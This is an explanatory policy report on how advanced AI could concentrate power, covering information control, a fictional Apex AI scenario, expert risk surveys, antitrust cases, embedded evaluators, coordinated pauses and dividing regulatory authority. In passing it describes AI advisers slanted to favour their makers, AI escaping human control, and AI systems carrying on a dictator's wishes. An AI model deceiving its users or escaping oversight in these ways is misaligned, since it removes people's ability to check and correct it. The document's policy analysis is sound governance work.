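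This objection is strong as long as people can still withhold their labor and politicians still need their votes. It is weaker for a later stage, because a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers. People would have to win lasting protections while they still had this power.

Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. A government could punish its critics by cutting their payments, unless courts or the constitution prevented it.

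The information route Hadshar describes would make it harder to oppose a small group taking control. Most people would resist such a group, so it would have a reason to keep them from noticing or organising. It could hide its most capable models, or build AI advisers that favour their makers. It could also use AI to lobby each member of Congress with a different offer. Events might also move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow.

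This route works only if people depend on a few sources of information, those who control the sources can slant them without being caught, and opponents are too slow or too divided to respond. Secrecy about frontier models is already common. But the persuasion experiments found moderate effects that partly fade within a month, and most people still get their news from several places. Competition also makes a slant in one assistant easier to spot when a rival gives a different answer. Hadshar doubts that this route alone would lead to extreme power concentration, and considers it the least studied of the three.

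### Where market power ends

Hadshar uses a fictional company, Apex AI, to show how the routes might combine. In 2029 Apex builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. Apex's lead gives it ordinary market power. It can charge high prices for a while, but a customer who dislikes them can wait for a rival's model.

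Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government then puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. Apex wants to merge with a competitor, Paradox, which would give the new company 60 percent of the compute that American AI uses. The president proposes to block the merger, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to a collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

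Apex has become unaccountable because everyone who could stop the merger relies on its systems to judge whether they should. Officials read forecasts from Apex's models, voters ask assistants that Apex or Paradox made, and nobody outside has a model good enough to find the bias. The president can still legally block the merger but has no independent evidence with which to defend the decision. Apex's 60 percent market share would not put it beyond the law by itself, and it lacks a majority on the council. Standard Oil once refined about 90 percent of America's oil, and the Supreme Court still broke it up in 1911.

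The story suggests that a real company is still accountable if a regulator or court can rule against it using evidence, experts and money that the company does not control. Today's developers mostly meet this test. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could order the companies to hand over documents when it studied the cloud partnerships. The test would become harder to meet if officials came to need a developer's help to understand its models.

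### Why it might last

Outsiders have ended some of the worst tyrannies. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, and lost power when Vietnam invaded. Hadshar argues that a regime with advanced AI could be much harder to remove. It would not need its people's labour, so they could not weaken it by refusing to work, and they could not match its force. AI systems could also keep following a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. If the regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because humanity would never recover its potential.

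A regime this secure might have less reason to be cruel, since rulers often repress people because they fear losing power. It might also make everyone rich. Hadshar finds neither argument very reassuring, because a ruler whom nobody can remove can change their mind at any time, and even a kind one could make a moral mistake permanent.

World rule also requires one side to win completely, and the United States and China currently limit each other. It is easier to imagine people in several countries losing the power to remove their governments, while those governments still have foreign rivals. That would be terrible for billions of people, but it would leave more chances of recovery than a single world regime.

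### How experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who judged 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw the group's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their answers. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the global collapse of democracy.

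Power centralisation ranked fourth for average severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that each scored 3.49. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments did nothing new, and 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective measures. Among all participants, 23.5 percent named it as one of their top three concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

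The 18 percent covers more outcomes than Hadshar's scenario, so it does not estimate how likely that scenario is. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if every democracy survived. An expert who expected one large financial crisis could have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship.

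The sample may also have raised the figure. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, some had volunteered for the study, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study's 95 percent confidence interval, from 12 to 25 percent, does not account for a bias that most participants share. The results are good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but the figure is not a reliable estimate of its probability.

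### Would fewer developers be safer?

The same experts rated competition between developers as slightly more severe than power centralisation. They feared that a race would lead companies or states to release unsafe systems. Rendall and colleagues warn that countries could enter the same "race to the bottom" on safety. If competition is that dangerous, reducing the number of developers could make AI safer even though it concentrates power.

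Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is then:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

A single project that took the same care would have a risk of only 2 percent. It might take even more care, because no competitor could overtake it while it tested a model. One set of dangerous models would also be easier to guard than five. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Hadshar accepts that a sole developer could reduce the risks of terrorism and of AI escaping human control.

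But a single project might be less careful, and in this example it would be the worse choice if its risk rose above 9.6 percent. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why it might. Competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, so competition improves safety in some ways. Merging the American developers could also alarm China into merging its own, which would replace a race between companies with a more dangerous one between states. Forethought concludes that the overall effect is very uncertain but probably bad, mainly because one project would hold so much power.

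### National, private or international

A national project could take several forms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalising existing developers, starting a separate government project, and partnering with companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers direct control by the US government and warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present system does.

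*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies are less secure than states and that nobody elected them to take decisions that could affect all of humanity. A national project would be more secure, but a government could use it to undermine democracy. The paper favours a partnership between companies and the United States and its allies, which it expects to be more secure than a company but less secure than a national project.

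An international project could include more countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a project would let developers who say they want to slow down do so without being overtaken. However, it would need a level of cooperation that may be unprecedented, and if it succeeded, it could become more powerful than any one of its members.

| | Several private developers | One national project | One international project |
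|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Pressure to cut corners, but rivals can expose mistakes | No race at home, but perhaps a faster one abroad | Members can slow down together if every leading country joins |
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Many models and companies to protect | Strong state security, but a more tempting target | One project to protect, but staff and officials from many countries |
| Abuse by those in charge | Nobody controls all the best models, but the public controls none of the companies | One government controls both the best AI and the armed forces | Members can restrain each other, unless the project outgrows them |

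In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that the two main benefits of an international project are that it could have a monopoly on developing AGI and could make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, to make the idea acceptable to Washington. This makes the project more realistic but weakens its protection against dictatorship, because the other members would have to enforce their rights against the country that operates the computers.

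Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a partial precedent, in which countries jointly built and owned a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s. The American member began with about 61 percent of the shares, so the leading country gave up little control at first. A satellite network was also much less dangerous to share than AGI, since no member could have used it to overpower the others.

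Private development could be more international too. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that private companies should develop AGI under government rules and let investors from around the world buy shares. It argues against nationalising the companies. Foreign investors would share the profits and have a reason to want the companies to succeed. But they would receive dividends only while the host government respected their rights as shareholders, and people with no savings would own no shares.

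The choice between a single project and several regulated developers depends partly on how dangerous a stolen model would be. If one copy could help a terrorist kill millions, the case for a single, heavily guarded project would be strong. Otherwise, several developers seem the better choice because they leave more room to correct a mistake. A government can merge five developers later if competition proves too dangerous, but it would find it much harder to split up a single project that already ran its defences and advised its ministers.

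## Ways to spread power or hold it to account

Governments can act long before anyone has a secure hold on power. They can change who owns the AI industry, who has access to its products, who can see what companies and agencies do, and who can refuse to cooperate. But almost every measure that weakens one holder of power strengthens another, often the body that enforces the measure.

### Blocking mergers

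Merger control lets an authority block a purchase, or attach conditions to it, before two companies combine, which is much easier than splitting them up afterwards. But it doesn't limit growth that comes from winning customers, and it can miss purchases of small companies.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open-weight models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) gives the price as $12.93 billion, 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face is far too small to meet that threshold. But the Commission did review Nvidia's purchase of another small company, Run:ai, in 2024. Nvidia challenged that review in court, and a ruling is due this month.

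The Hugging Face purchase would barely change the usual measures of concentration, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models. The danger is that Nvidia could make models on the site easier to run on its own chips than on a competitor's. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chips and clouds. An authority could make that promise binding, but would have to check for years that Nvidia kept it.

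The table lists the main competition cases involving AI.

| Case | Authority | Question | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | US Justice Department | Could Nvidia tie developers to its chips? | Inquiry reported in October 2026 |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | EU court | Can the Commission review such a small purchase? | Ruling due in December 2026 |
| Arm, a chip designer | FTC | Does Arm use its processor designs against customers it competes with? | Investigation reported in May 2026 |
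| Google search | US Justice Department | How should Google's illegal monopoly end? | Order to share some search data, September 2025 |
| Google's AI summaries | European Commission | Does Google use publishers' articles on unfair terms? | Investigation opened in December 2025 |
| Assistants on WhatsApp | European Commission | Can Meta exclude rival assistants? | Investigation opened in December 2025 |
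| Google search | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Does Google need special rules? | Yes, from October 2025, including for AI summaries |

The British authority also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It decided in 2024 and 2025 that it could not review any of them as mergers.

Some experts think the authorities should do less. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that the partnerships are probably an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms supply money and compute while developers build models. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, who saw no concentration problem because at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking one another.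 His argument works well for models but less well for chips, because most of those laboratories depend on Nvidia and TSMC.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect rules set in advance to work better than lawsuits. The Google case supports their view. The Justice Department sued in October 2020 and obtained remedies almost five years later, when many people were already using chatbots instead of a search engine.

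### Separating clouds from models

A government could ban cloud companies from owning AI developers. In 1906, Congress prohibited railways from carrying most goods they produced, because a railway that owned a coal mine could overcharge rival mines for transport. A similar rule for AI would make Google choose between its cloud business and DeepMind, and make Amazon and Google sell their shares in Anthropic.

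Separation would remove the reason to favour one developer over another. But it could raise prices, since two companies with market power may each add a markup. Developers would also lose some of their richest investors. This loss became an issue in the Google case, where the Justice Department first proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The department dropped the idea in March 2025 after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would help its larger competitors.

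A milder rule would leave ownership alone but stop a cloud division from passing customers' secrets to the same company's model developers. This would address one concern the FTC's staff raised about the partnerships. Britain has required the telephone company BT to run its network separately since 2005, so that competitors can use it on equal terms. In 2017 the regulator demanded a stricter separation because BT still had too much influence over decisions about the network. A cloud regulator would probably need similar patience and the right to inspect companies' internal prices and messages.

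### Duties to give access

A non-discrimination duty requires a company to serve competitors on the same terms as everyone else. It might have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, and it could stop Google from giving rival developers worse chips than it gives its own. But it doesn't create more chips, so a regulator would still have to decide who waits when compute is scarce.

Regulators with this power sometimes end up protecting the companies they supervise. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railways from charging some customers unfairly. In 1935 it put the commission in charge of trucking as well, and for decades the commission kept out many new trucking companies that would have competed with the railways.

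Interoperability rules require different companies' products to work together, or let customers take their data with them when they switch. Since 2018, Britain's largest banks have had to share a customer's records with other approved services if the customer asks. More than 15 million people and businesses now use such services. The same rule for personal AI agents would let someone move their preferences and past orders to a competitor. This would weaken the companies that own the agents, but it would also give more companies access to private data, including some that might sell it.

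From January 2027, EU law will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch to a competitor. This should help small customers, but it won't release an AI developer from a promise to spend a minimum amount with its cloud provider. For a company like Anthropic, that promise is a much stronger reason to stay than switching fees are.

Access rules can also help large competitors more than small ones. Godoy reports for Reuters that the judge in the Google case ordered the company to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies. OpenAI may benefit more than a start-up would, since it has more engineers and compute to use the data.

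### Public compute and open weights

Public compute means computers that a government pays for and lends to researchers or small companies. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much compute.

Renting 100,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour per chip would cost $1.75 billion and provide less than 6 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Public compute therefore can't create a rival to the frontier developers at a price most governments would pay. But it can let universities test models and train smaller ones without asking a company's permission. It also gives the officials who allocate it influence over research, and it usually adds to Nvidia's sales.

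Open-weight models spread power more cheaply. The main objection is that criminals can remove a model's safeguards and misuse it, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released.

Supporters of open models reply that a ban in one country would not remove models that people have already downloaded or that foreign companies release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that Chinese laboratories are now the global default for open-weight AI. It calls for a legal safe harbour for American laboratories, which would protect them from certain lawsuits if they met set conditions. Open models also let hospitals and banks look for weaknesses in their own software without sending private data to a developer.

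The reply is convincing for a model that adds little to what is already available, but much weaker for the first model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A government could separate the two cases by requiring developers to test a model for the most dangerous abilities before releasing its weights. Open weights also let security agencies use a model without the limits its developer sets.

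### Bargaining together

Publishers and authors supply information that AI companies need, but each has little power alone. Suppose an AI company would lose $100 million a year if 1,000 local newspapers all withdrew their articles, but almost nothing if only one did. A newspaper negotiating alone could demand very little. If all 1,000 bargained together, they could ask for up to $100,000 each per year. The full amount would let the struggling newspaper in the earlier example break even.

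Competition law generally treats an agreement among competitors on price as a cartel, so newspapers usually need special permission to bargain collectively. Australia gave them permission in 2021 and threatened to let an arbitrator set the price if talks failed. Google and Meta then agreed to pay publishers roughly A$200 million a year. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there instead, which suggests that collective bargaining works only when the buyer needs what the sellers have.

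Authors can also act together in court. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few authors could have afforded such a case on their own. But large publishers can dominate a bargaining group, and payments that only rich AI companies can afford may keep new developers out.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

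Most other checks depend on someone knowing what a company has done. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The law's fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Disclosure can still give journalists, investors and courts evidence they would not otherwise have, but they can learn little from it about dangers the company has failed to notice.

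Whistleblowers can reveal what official reports leave out. In 2024, the press revealed that former OpenAI employees could lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI then dropped the condition. SB 53 now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, with the strongest protection for those whose job is to manage such risks. Few similar protections work well in security agencies, where an employee who takes secret evidence to a journalist may go to prison. Employees there can instead complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but the public may never hear about the complaint.

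### Evaluators inside companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October | November |
| Evaluators | METR, with others on lesser terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
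| Access | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Each evaluator works within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because OpenAI can ask METR to delay a report until the findings matter less. But OpenAI has given access to a wider range of evaluators, who may be less likely to all miss the same problem.

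METR has already published a report that was awkward for its host, Anthropic. The report, on Anthropic's acceleration, came out weeks after Amodei had called for a slowdown, a contrast ABC News put in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But Anthropic's cuts to the report show that even "narrow" redactions can stop outsiders from checking a result.

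Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank examiners have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns much less may hope to be hired by an AI company.

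Legal authority would help, but it isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, government supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings about it. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

AI evaluators have little legal authority under Washington's current approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits instead, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

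### The power to refuse

A warrant requirement lets a judge refuse a search before it happens. It limits police and intelligence agencies and gives courts more power, but judges usually hear only the government's side. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The surveillance court had approved all four applications.

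Warrant rules also need to cover searches where a model finds an American nobody named. Congress could require a warrant before any software shows an analyst an American's private messages, and extend the rule to data that agencies now buy.

Legislators can refuse an agency money or change its powers. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed illegal spying on Americans. Its work led Congress to create permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, to require court approval for much national security surveillance. These committees still depend on the agencies for information. While the Senate intelligence committee was investigating the CIA's use of torture, CIA officers improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using.

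Companies can also refuse work or bar certain uses in their contracts, but an agency can then turn to another supplier. Google let a drone-imagery contract with the Pentagon expire after thousands of employees protested in 2018, and other companies took over the work. Similarly, the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI when Anthropic held to its limits on use. If Congress wrote such limits into law, an agency could not avoid them by changing supplier, and elected politicians, rather than a company's chief executive, would be responsible for them.

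### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The hardest conflict between spreading power and making AI safer concerns an agreed slowdown. A developer that pauses alone loses its place to a competitor, and none of the laboratories paused after a 2023 open letter called for it. Pausing together would give them more time to make their models safe without losing ground to each other, but competitors who agree to produce less usually break competition law.

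Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett would work:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers learn of the failure.
3. The others stop work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

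American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output, and a formal agreement among developers to pause could be one of them. A developer that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. The risk is intermediate if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The legal risk grows as the scheme becomes more effective, because the promises and penalties that stop developers from cheating are also good evidence of an agreement.

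A court might not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more open to a safety argument about a catastrophe that would harm people outside the market. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and a state or a customer could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

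Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Within days, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Public support for a rival's idea doesn't prove an agreement, but the case shows why the companies' lawyers might be nervous.

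### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 separately reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption.

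The suspicion that a pause would protect the leaders is reasonable, because developers could keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones, and their customers would have no better model to switch to. The leaders would keep their advantage if the pause stopped every developer at its present level, but others could catch up if it stopped only the most advanced.

Congress had considered a smaller change. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also looks for ways to allow joint testing and information sharing while keeping the main principles of competition law.

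For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge companies' plans. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

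Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They would instead give the companies' safety talks a proper structure until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Companies could then discuss dangers without a general licence to collude. In practice, a review letter could limit the talks to matters like test results and security flaws, and exclude prices and release dates. This poses a much smaller risk to competition than an exemption, but it wouldn't give developers a way to enforce a pause.

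In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that ordinary law could slow dangerous projects by itself. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, investors will avoid products that could cause a disaster. Lawsuits helped make cars safer in this way. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst catastrophes.

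### Amodei's plan for a speed limit

A law could solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains that a government agency could block a training run as well as a release if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

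The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. If a model takes *b* days to build and the wait lasts *w* days, the number of generations in a year is:

365 ÷ (b + w)

| Days to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait makes little difference while models take months to build, but it matters a lot if AI shortens that to weeks. The formula probably exaggerates the effect, because a developer could keep using its previous model during the wait. The developer might also split one big improvement into many small ones and claim that none was a new model.

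Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). That gap illustrates his argument that companies need a common rule. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day for shared limits on AI's abilities, but according to Parekh it includes no role for government and no means of enforcement.

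Critics call Amodei's plan regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks made this charge, and Karpf had already made a similar one in September. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as audits it already undergoes.

This objection has some force because fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Ten evaluators earning $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.006 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate but 8 percent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. A law could avoid the problem by covering only the largest developers, as SB 53 mostly does.

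Other parts of the plan would not obviously help Anthropic. A speed limit would most constrain the company whose research was speeding up fastest because of AI, which may well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. These provisions would make regulatory capture harder, because a company that influenced the federal regulator would still face state officials and juries.

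### When rules for companies strengthen agencies

An agency that can block a training run has power over any developer that wants to build a better model. If the same government also wants to buy that model, it can use this power to make demands that go beyond safety. Suppose a developer refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance while another office in the administration is deciding whether its next model is safe enough to train. The developer might reconsider its refusal even if nobody makes an explicit threat.

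To test a model, officials need access to it, and probably to the developer's research as well. A security agency could use the same access to find hacking tools. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken over technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. A safety law could make such a takeover easier by putting inspectors, records and legal powers in place beforehand.

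Companies are exposed to this even without a law. The government already influences releases through a secret framework, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a series of government interventions in individual companies, made under few published standards. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. A published law could reduce the agencies' power if it replaced informal pressure, but would increase it if officials could use both.

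### Dividing the authority

Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split up the agency and gave these conflicting jobs to separate bodies. The table shows how a similar division could work for frontier AI.

| Task | Who would do it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | A civilian technical institute | It publishes its methods and results, except for dangerous details |
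| Blocking training or release | A civilian regulator | It follows published criteria and gives written reasons by a deadline |
| Advising on secret threats | The NSA | It cannot make the decision or choose a developer's customers |
| Buying models | The Pentagon and other agencies | They have no part in safety approvals |
| Hearing appeals | A court | Its judges can read the secret evidence |

Britain similarly divides authority over surveillance. Since the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the most intrusive warrants have generally needed approval from both a minister and a senior judge. A minister who wants to spy on a critic therefore has to persuade a judge whose career does not depend on the government.

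Oversight is harder to capture when it is split between two independent bodies. If a company or an agency has a 20 percent chance of capturing each one, it has a 4 percent chance of capturing both. That chance is much higher if one president can dismiss the heads of both bodies. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the law allowed him to do so only for reasons such as neglect of duty. State regulators and private plaintiffs are more independent of the president, but they rarely have access to secret evidence.

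Dividing authority among several bodies also slows decisions. If a model began attacking hospitals, a regulator could not wait for an institute, an agency and a court to finish their reviews. A law could let the regulator order the model stopped at once, with the order expiring after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Officials could then not keep the emergency power on their own authority, and the developer would know when and where it could challenge the order.
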